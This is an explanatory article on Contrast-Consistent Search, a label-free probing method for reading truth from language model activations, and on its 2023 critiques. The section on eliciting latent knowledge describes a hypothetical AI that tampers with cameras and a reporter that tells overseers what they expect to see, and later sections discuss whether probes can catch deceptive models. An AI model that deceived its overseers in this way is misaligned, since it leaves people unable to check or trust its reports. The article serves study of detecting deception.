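# Contrast-Consistent Search: looking for what a language model knows without labels

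## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and its empirical version, 2021–2022

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is a method for inferring, from a language model's internal computations, whether the model represents a statement as true. It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, whereas most methods of this kind learn from examples that people have marked true or false. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt introduced CCS in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022).

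AI safety researchers paid attention to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) because it looked like a first experimental step towards eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had set out this problem a year earlier. Critics showed in 2023 that CCS can find something other than what a model knows, and researchers have been trying to repair or replace it since.

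### Activations, probes and directions

A language model takes in a text and computes which words are likely to come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A list of 4,096 activations, for example, marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where texts that have something in common often lie near each other.

A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of the text from the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. It leaves the model itself unchanged. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results together with a constant, and convert the total into a probability. For activations h, weights w and a constant b,

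p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probability it outputs depends only on how far the activations lie along that direction. If a probe can separate positive reviews from negative ones, the activations contain a direction for sentiment.

Researchers usually set the probe's weights by training it on labelled examples. That is easy for film reviews, which anyone can read and label. But the questions that motivate ELK have answers that nobody knows, so nobody can write the labels.

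### How training can reward false statements

Language models learn by imitating human text, and developers often then train them further on human ratings of their answers. Either step can teach a model to give false answers. Imitation copies the mistakes of the people who wrote the text, as Burns and colleagues point out, and ratings reward errors that the raters miss. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, adds that the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one. It also cites research in which honesty declined after training on human ratings, unless developers took steps to prevent it.

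A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the information needed to give the right one. For example, a model trained on both a popular misconception and its correction may well have enough information to tell them apart, but still produce the misconception because training rewarded it.

More careful labelling does not remove the difficulty. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even if the training answers contain no mistakes, "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" both fit them perfectly, so training does not favour either policy.

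### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a precise problem with a story about a diamond. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects the diamond from thieves. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and computes what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences, people or a model trained on their judgements evaluate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the sequence that looks best.

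Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without also predicting the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" about the tampering, and this is the latent knowledge. Installing more cameras may help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on it, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat the extra sensors too, and people would be constantly competing with their own security system.

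People would prefer to ask the predictor questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious design adds a second output, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers such questions. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer honestly in scenes they cannot follow.

To show how this can fail, the report models both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows marking which depends on which. The two nets need not match. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of these reporters:

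- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene in the training set, so they have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and so has a lower loss than the honest reporter.

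Most of the report is a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to favour the direct translator, and a "breaker", who looks for a case that defeats it. The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the footage, since the operator knows what happened. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that gives the best answer any person could infer from the evidence. It detects the operator's tricks but misses an attack that uses physics no human understands. The builder might instead penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. That fails if the predictor's net is so large that translating it is more complex than simulating a human.

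In one of these proposals, which is close to the idea behind CCS, the builder compares the reporter's answers across different inputs. If two nearly identical scenes both contain tampering, but it is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only in that scene is probably simulating a human. The breaker answers that training with this check would produce a reporter that is good at looking consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to settle what is true, but they say this argument is far from conclusive. Their suspicion still matters for CCS, which relies on a single consistency rule and a requirement that answers be confident.

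A single plausible counterexample, however unlikely, defeats a strategy in this game. The standard is this strict because a method may work on systems of roughly human ability and fail soon after they pass it, with little warning and little time to find another. A researcher working on paper can also reject many strategies in the time it takes to implement one. The report offsets the strict standard by considering only plain facts about the world, and only cases where the model answers wrongly though it clearly knows better. It doesn't formally define knowledge but lists signs of it, including that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model's good predictions depend on that feature. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

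The report also briefly discusses reading knowledge directly from a network. In a very simple case, a single neuron might represent whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could look at that neuron, but they would still have to rule out that it represents whether a human thinks the diamond is there. ELK is hard when familiar concepts are complicated functions of the model's internals. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

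### Burns's empirical version

Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, studied the problem experimentally. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a companion post to the CCS paper, Burns (2022) asks how to make "GPT-n" honest. GPT-n is an imagined successor to OpenAI's GPT-3 that knows far more than people do. It might, for example, have learned to predict future news articles very well. If GPT-n is trained on human ratings, either it makes only claims that people can assess, which wastes much of its knowledge, or it makes claims they cannot assess, some of them false.

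So far this is the same problem as ELK, but Burns does not require a solution that works in the worst case. He is willing to use regularities that neural networks happen to have, and he assumes that GPT-n does not actively try to obscure its own representations. He thinks much theoretical alignment work is ungrounded or intractable, while much empirical work would not carry over to models that surpass people.

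Burns proposes unsupervised methods, which use no labels, as a middle course between the two. Because these methods don't rely on human labels, they have no reason to behave differently once people no longer know the answers, so success on questions people can check gives some evidence about questions they cannot. Burns's strict sense of "unsupervised" excludes reading off GPT-3's own answers, because GPT-3 learned to predict what humans would say. The CCS paper avoids using model outputs for the same reason. Burns concedes that current models may represent only roughly what a human would call true, in which case success with them is weaker evidence about a model whose representation of what is true differs from a human's.

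Burns's argument that such a search could work starts from the observation that networks learn features that help them predict. True text tends to come with more true text, so tracking truth should help a language model predict text, much as tracking sentiment does. Networks also often represent features in a simple form. Word representations obey arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, and linear probes accurately classify photographs from the activations of image models trained without labels. Truth has a logical structure that few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so a researcher can search for a feature that behaves this way without knowing which statements are true.

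Burns was careful about how much the paper had established. He did not claim to have shown:

- that future models will represent truth simply when humans do not know the answer (he predicted that they would, but the experiments have no bearing on it);
- that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense;
- that anyone can separate what a model believes from what a human would say;
- that CCS can recover knowledge beyond the human level;
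- that CCS can catch a model that is actively deceiving people;
- that the method is ready for practical use, since it still sometimes did no better than chance.

For superhuman knowledge and for deception, he thought the main obstacle was the lack of good tests.

Burns also doubted that CCS as it stood would find what GPT-n believes. He worried least about its unreliability, which he expected ordinary refinement to fix. He worried more that GPT-n might know a great deal without ever computing whether a given sentence is true. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has superhuman concepts that are unconnected to language, and some of a language model's knowledge could be similarly unconnected to sentences. His remaining worry was again the human simulator. GPT-n would still learn to predict human text, so it would presumably represent what a human would say about each sentence, and CCS might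 find that feature instead of GPT-n's own beliefs. Both are truth-like features, meaning that the probabilities they give to a statement and its negation add up to one (negation consistency).

Burns addresses the missing link to language with a thought experiment. Someone gives GPT-n a list of questions that no human can answer, each with its correct answer, and then one more question. A good enough predictor should continue the list correctly if it has the knowledge, and to do that it has to represent which answers are true. No human could write such a list, but Burns suggests that a prompt might have the same effect if GPT-n infers from it that a truthful and superhuman speaker probably wrote the text.

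His answer to the human-simulator worry is a chain of four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Whether a sentence is true and whether a human would think so are both useful for prediction. Whether Bill Gates in particular would think so is not, unless the prompt asks.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for instance by running CCS, then searching for another consistent feature that is uncorrelated with the one already found, and so on.
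3. One of them is what the model itself believes.
4. Researchers can pick that one out without labels.

Burns imagined that the last step would be a choice among two to eight candidate features (one to three bits of information). Even 1,024 candidates, or ten bits, did not seem very different to him. For the case where only two features remain, he borrowed an idea from the researcher Beth Barnes. On questions far beyond human knowledge, the "what a human would say" feature should stay near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident one way or the other. A feature for what a misaligned AI would say is harder to exclude, because it would also be confident. Burns guessed that lying takes deliberate tracking, so the simulated liar's lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of the honest feature.

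A reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when someone is deceiving them. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people have no opinion. He granted that the scheme would fail if anyone optimised against it. His reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the feature that stands out on questions people can't answer is also the right one to trust when the camera shows a fake diamond. The argument also depends on there being few truth-like features, an assumption that critics challenged in 2023.

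### Simplicity or supervision

In a long comment under the post, someone else working on ELK agreed with much of it but thought that Burns had emphasized the wrong point. The commenter argued that unsupervised methods work well mainly when a model represents truth simply, and that supervised methods with a complexity penalty need nearly the same assumption. If a linear probe can read truth from the activations, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, so extracting the model's beliefs should be fairly easy with or without labels. If the model represents truth in a complicated way, leaving out the labels does not help.

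On this view, labels can only make a method more likely to work, and doing without them is mainly a form of validation, because needing labels to get good performance is a reason to suspect that the probe has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training examples. The commenter wanted evidence on a different question, whether "report the truth" is simpler for a network than "give whatever answer minimises the loss". They thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level, but did not find Burns's argument for it very convincing. They also wanted such methods tried on systems like Go-playing programs, which never trained on human sentences.

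Burns accepted the point about validation, but he wanted to go beyond simplicity and collect enough properties of truth that only one feature could satisfy them all. He did not expect human oversight to help much with that. He also expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, and asked the commenter what would make the two cases different.

Burns put the probability of his hypothesis at about 75–80%, and guessed that the commenter might say 60%. But the hypothesis holds either if GPT-n represents the truth of superhuman statements by default, or if developers can easily modify it to do so with a suitable prompt or a change in training. Most of Burns's probability came from the second possibility.

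## How Contrast-Consistent Search works and what it achieved in December 2022

CCS uses a trained language model and a list of yes-no questions to produce a linear probe that answers further questions of the same kind. The procedure in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* begins by writing out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but nobody has to know which. Any two answers that exclude each other will work, so the two texts for a film review can end in "positive" and "negative".

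The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), usually in the last layer. These activations are h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text.

### Removing the "Yes" and the "No"

h⁺ and h⁻ differ in two main ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters here, but the first satisfies negation consistency just as well. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent and confident, but useless for answering questions.

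CCS therefore normalises the two groups separately. With μ⁺ and s⁺ for the mean and standard deviation of the activations over all the "Yes" texts, and μ⁻ and s⁻ for the same quantities over all the "No" texts,

h̃⁺ = (h⁺ − μ⁺) / s⁺ and h̃⁻ = (h⁻ − μ⁻) / s⁻.

Both groups are now centred at zero, so they no longer form two separate clusters. The difference between true and false remains because each group contains both true and false texts. Burns and colleagues note that CCS doesn't work without subtracting the means, while the division matters less.

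Angsten and Hays (2023) pointed out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that this step assumes "Yes" is the right answer about half the time. Suppose that along some direction true texts sit at +1 and false texts at −1. If "Yes" is right half the time, both group means are 0 and the true and false halves of each pair stay 2 apart. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, the "Yes" group averages +0.8 and the "No" group −0.8. After the subtraction, the halves of a typical pair are only 0.4 apart, so a little noise can reverse them. If "Yes" is always right, the difference vanishes.

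Angsten and Hays found that accuracy dropped considerably once the split between the two answers reached about 20/80 on film reviews and about 10/90 on a dataset of logical inferences. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their datasets, which requires labels. Some questions, such as whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, should nearly always have the answer "No", and nobody could balance the data for them without already knowing the answers.

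### The two losses

CCS applies one linear probe to both halves of each pair:

p⁺ = σ(w·h̃⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·h̃⁻ + b).

Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the two texts gets a probability of zero.

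Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05.

A useless probe can minimise either term alone. Outputting 0.5 for every text makes the consistency loss zero, and outputting 0 for every text makes the confidence loss zero. When the terms are added, these two probes have total losses of 0.25 and 1. The best constant output is 0.4, which minimises (2p − 1)² + p² and gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, four times the loss of the probe in the cat example.

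The confidence loss does more than rule out the constant 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 using each loss alone, with a slightly modified confidence loss. On five datasets where full CCS reached 87–100%, the confidence loss alone reached 81–100% and the consistency loss alone only 60–70%. Blocking the constant solution by other means hardly improved the results of the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem argue that along a direction where the activations barely vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so every pair automatically adds up to about one. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions where the activations vary a lot, and the right answer often lies along one of these because of how people construct contrast pairs.

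Burns and colleagues ran the training from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "Yes":

score = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

In the cat example this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. For a linear probe, this means that w·(h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) is positive, since the constant b cancels out. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, concluded from this that CCS classifies only the difference between the two halves of a pair, so it can succeed even if no boundary in activation space separates the true texts from the false ones. They also advised against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, the outputs for one part of a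 model looked far more confident than those for another part, but their accuracy was only 52%, compared with 98% for the other part.

### Which side is true

The loss does not indicate which side of the probe is "true". Reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so the probe in the cat example would output 0.1 and 0.8 and answer "No". Its loss on that pair would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, slightly lower than before. The difference comes from the form of the confidence loss, and the two losses are equal when the pair's probabilities add up to exactly one.

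Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on each test set and reported the higher figure. This uses the labels, but only for that one choice, and it means no reported accuracy on a test set can be below 50%.

An appendix to the paper describes how to tell which side of the probe means "true" without using labels. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true. The sentence "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must therefore be false, so the side it lands on is the false side. Joining the two statements with "or" instead gives a sentence that must be true. Burns and colleagues said this should work in principle, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

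The idea depends on the probe handling compound sentences well enough. *CCS on compound sentences*, a set of experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3, found that probes trained on simple answers were about 76% accurate on simple answers and 75% on "and" sentences, but only 61–64% on "or" sentences, perhaps because "or" is ambiguous. An accuracy of 75% could be enough to pick the right side, since a researcher can take the majority result across many "and" sentences, provided the errors do not favor one side.

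### Results on the models of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. GPT-J predicts text one token at a time, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to fill in gaps in text. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, logical inference, story completion, reading comprehension and physical common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for training and the rest for testing, and phrased the questions in about nine ways per dataset.

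The researchers mainly compared Contrast-Consistent Search with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model is right when simply asked. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also calibrated the zero-shot answers by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. For an upper bound, they trained a linear probe on the same activations with the correct labels.

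| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on contrast pairs | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 78.0% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.3% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 90.7% |
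| Mean without T0 | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, 4.0 percentage points more than calibrated zero-shot. The ceiling, a probe trained with labels, scored 16.5 points more than calibrated zero-shot, so CCS closed about 24% of the gap (about 40% measured from the uncalibrated answers). The ceiling is an imperfect measure of what the models knew, because the probe can also learn what a particular dataset counts as correct.

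The researchers estimated the standard error of these averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so the lead over zero-shot is unlikely to be due to which questions they sampled. But the lead depends heavily on which models they chose. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 12.7 points on T5, and without T5 the average lead would be just under 2 points. On GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like GPT-3, CCS reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

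CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

Burns and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on all the others, to check that the probes had not just picked up a quirk of one dataset. Accuracy was usually close to that of a probe trained on the test dataset, even when the answers changed from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No". Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than CCS without transfer. This suggests that the models represented something like correctness in a similar way across tasks. The researchers did normalise each new dataset with its own means, which helped the transfer somewhat.

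CCS also often needed little data. It sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied a lot between datasets. For these trials the researchers used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and choosing that prompt again requires labels.

### Whether CCS merely recovers the model's answers

CCS is meant to find knowledge that a model's output does not reveal, so it has to do more than recover the answer the model is about to give. Beating zero-shot accuracy is some evidence that it does. Burns and colleagues looked for further evidence in the middle layers, which are further from the output, and found that CCS worked better there than in the last layers for T5 and UnifiedQA.

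Another test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in gaps in text, with the word "positive" or "negative" placed in the middle of the prompt, before the review. The model's output at the end of such a prompt should contain little information about the review's sentiment. CCS still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

In the test closest to the purpose of CCS, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that telescopes work using beams emitted by the eye. A model that imitates its context might then give wrong answers even if it "knows" better. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the model's encoder rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. On the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS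 fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Misleading prompts had little effect on the other five models. Their zero-shot accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points, and it rose for RoBERTa and GPT-J. CCS itself lost about 3 points on both DeBERTa and T0. The evidence that CCS is more robust therefore comes from only one of the six models.

Even for UnifiedQA, it is unclear what the prefix did. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so unfamiliar text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. They did find some evidence of imitation. On film reviews, the prefix made UnifiedQA favour irrelevant words, many of them numbers, and several of the absurd answers in the prefix contained numbers. But favouring a number as the answer to a question about a film review is a sign of confusion rather than of concealing a known answer.

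### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without the CCS loss. They took the difference h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ for each pair, used PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and classified each pair by which side of zero it fell on along that direction. This method reached 69.2% accuracy in the main comparison and 70.1% in a table in the appendix, against 71.2% for CCS. A variant that finds a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters reached 69.8%. The researchers took these results as a sign that truth is a salient feature of the activations, and so easy to find.

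In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Scott Emmons (2023) concluded that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's performance, because PCA and the clustering variant reach 97% and 98% of its accuracy. Other researchers usually attributed the method's success to its new loss and hardly mentioned the pairs.

Those percentages slightly understate how useful the loss was, since guessing already gives 50%. PCA's gain over guessing is about 91% of CCS's. Its gain over calibrated zero-shot is only half of CCS's 4-point gain, or nearly three quarters with the appendix figure. Fry and colleagues found no advantage for CCS in a smaller comparison on five datasets, where PCA averaged 73.1% and CCS 71.1%. They too credited the paired data.

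Emmons suggested that the constant b, which CCS has and PCA lacks, might explain the remaining difference. The constant cancels out of the final answer, so it could matter only by influencing which direction training finds.

PCA is also less different from CCS than it looks. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After normalisation both have a mean of zero, so the quantity that PCA maximises is

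Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. Emmons, who credits Nora Belrose with this decomposition, thinks it explains why such different methods give similar results. A standard method applied to contrast pairs already rewards consistency, even without a loss designed around the logic of truth, so the comparison does not show that consistency is irrelevant.

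The choice between PCA and CCS sometimes matters. Schouten and Bloem found that PCA matched CCS on most datasets when they took Llama 2's activations at the answer word. When they used the full stop after the answer instead, PCA fell to 51–56% on three datasets where CCS typically reached 92–98%. On those datasets, the second or fourth principal component classified the statements well, but the first did not. PCA fails if some other difference within the pairs varies more than truth does, but minimizing the CCS loss can sometimes still find the right direction.

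### Limits that the paper states

CCS needs a direction in the model's activations that separates true inputs from false ones, so the model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and must do so while processing it. Burns and colleagues did not know exactly when models meet these conditions. They left several improvements to later work, including additional consistency rules, better-calibrated probabilities and an extension to questions without a clear yes-or-no answer.

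"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" did not test Contrast-Consistent Search on lie detection. That use might require changes to the method to ensure that it recovers whether an input is true rather than what the model says about it.

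## The critiques of 2023: other features pass the same test

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. In one result that favoured CCS, a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was picking up something the datasets share.

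Roger also measured untrained probes with random weights. On some of the easier datasets, their accuracy averaged about 75%, partly because no probe can score below 50% in this evaluation, but also because many directions in these activations carry information about the right answer. Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50%. He added that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

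### Twenty orthogonal probes

Using an idea of Nora Belrose's, Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles (orthogonal) to those before it. Average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first probe reached 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions were often good classifiers too. If each direction can be included or left out, picking one combination takes 20 bits of information, while Burns had imagined needing one to three.

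Burns answered that 20 directions need not represent 20 different features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space of thousands of dimensions, many flat boundaries will separate them, and they may all give nearly the same answers. He wanted to know how many of the probes disagreed about what is true, which the experiment did not measure.

Another experiment by Roger fits this reading. He subtracted the average activations of the false texts from those of the true texts, then removed the resulting direction from all the activations. Both CCS and a supervised linear probe then fell to about 50% accuracy.

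A toy case from the discussion shows how both findings can hold. Every true text is at (1, 1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, −1). Each activation alone classifies every text correctly, so three orthogonal probes have perfect accuracy. The difference of the means points along (1, 1, 1), and removing that direction moves every text to (0, 0, 0).

Burns took the result as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature. But these datasets contain questions people have already answered. If the model had one feature for what is true and another for what people think is true, the two would agree on nearly all of these questions, and removing the difference of the means would remove both.

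Roger also found that many of the probes were not very consistent. On questions outside the training set, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Probes often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, but accuracy stayed high because the true half usually still got the higher probability. Burns did not think this mattered much, since CCS needs no labels and a researcher can always add the questions of interest to the training set. That is a fair reply if accuracy is the goal, but Burns's plan for more advanced models depends on finding truth-like features, and a probe that is inconsistent on new questions has not found one.

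### Sentences and their negations

Most of the original contrast pairs combined a fairly long prompt with each of two answers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used simpler pairs, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained CCS probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b for statements about science and about companies. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs reported in detail, but their accuracy was only 50–57%.

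In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect the negation. In the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035, although only about half of each group was true. Normalisation is supposed to prevent this by giving w·h̃ + b the same average in both groups, so a linear probe could hardly separate them so cleanly. These probes were small neural networks with 100 hidden neurons, which can use differences between the groups other than the mean. But Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with the other designs they tried, so the type of probe is probably not the whole explanation.

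Supervised probes also did poorly on negated statements. When trained on labelled statements about other subjects, they classified 81–83% of the science statements correctly, but only 37–41% of the negated ones. LLaMA 30b may not have had a clear direction for truth that covered both kinds of sentence, and in that case no choice of loss would have made CCS work.

Levinstein and Herrmann also make an argument that does not depend on this experiment. Take the property "true and commonly believed". Its negation is "false or not commonly believed", and for any statement x and any property P,

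Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for truth. Requiring the probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann think it would not come close to isolating truth.

They also doubt that a probe's outputs are the model's degrees of belief. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair has a loss of 0.16, and outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead would reduce the loss almost to zero, however uncertain the model is. The model also may not use the information that a probe extracts. In their analogy, a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can do well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the resulting forecasts are not what the uncle believes.

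### Two theorems

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this objection. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and they had been trying to build a deception detector with CCS.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. According to Theorem 1, there is a probe that has a CCS loss of zero and answers every question according to h. That probe is

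p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence loss is [min(h, 1 − h)]², which is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The score is ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe's answer is whatever h assigns.

Theorem 2 extends the result to real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Given any probe and any rule g for answering the questions, we can build a new probe by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's answer differs from g. The new probe answers according to g and has the same loss.

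The losses are exactly equal because Farquhar and colleagues replace the original confidence loss, which favours outputs near 0, with a symmetric one. The new loss is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the cat example, it is 0.01 both before and after the swap.

Neither theorem shows that a linear probe could compute these outputs from a model's activations, or that training would find such a probe. A model may well have no direction that represents whether a question has an even number of letters. But the theorems do mean that the loss alone can't show that CCS finds knowledge. Which low-loss probe CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that these will favour knowledge.

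### How a random word can be consistent

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features CCS finds in practice. In their simplest experiment, they took pairs of texts about film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half.

It is not obvious how CCS could pick this up. A probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" gives both halves of a pair the same probability, so its consistency loss is 1, the highest possible. In an online discussion of the paper, Rohin Shah, one of its authors, explained that the probe instead combines the word with the answer:

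| Answer in the text | Text ends in "Banana" | Text ends in "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 1 | 0 |
| "negative" | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a contrast pair, and its two probabilities add up to one. The score is ½ [1 + (1 − 0)] = 1 for a "Banana" pair and ½ [0 + (1 − 1)] = 0 for a "Shed" pair. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, and its final answer depends only on the random word.

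Normalisation does not remove this pattern. It subtracts the average of the "positive" texts from one row and the average of the "negative" texts from the other. Half the texts in each row end in each word, so both averages are 0.5 and every entry falls by the same amount. A stronger normalisation that removed the pattern could also remove truth, which has the same pattern. If the columns were "favourable review" and "unfavourable review", the 1s would mark the true texts.

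A linear probe can only produce this table if the model represents the combination along a separate direction, because no weighted sum of "the answer is positive" and "the word is Banana" produces it. Another researcher thought this implausible and tested it on Llama 2, using statements about where cities are. Half of the statements started with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious use. The probes still worked after the researcher normalised the sentences with and without "not" separately. They failed on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, so the combination seems to result from what the model learned, though nobody in the discussion had a satisfying explanation for it.

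### What CCS found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that predicts text one token at a time. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

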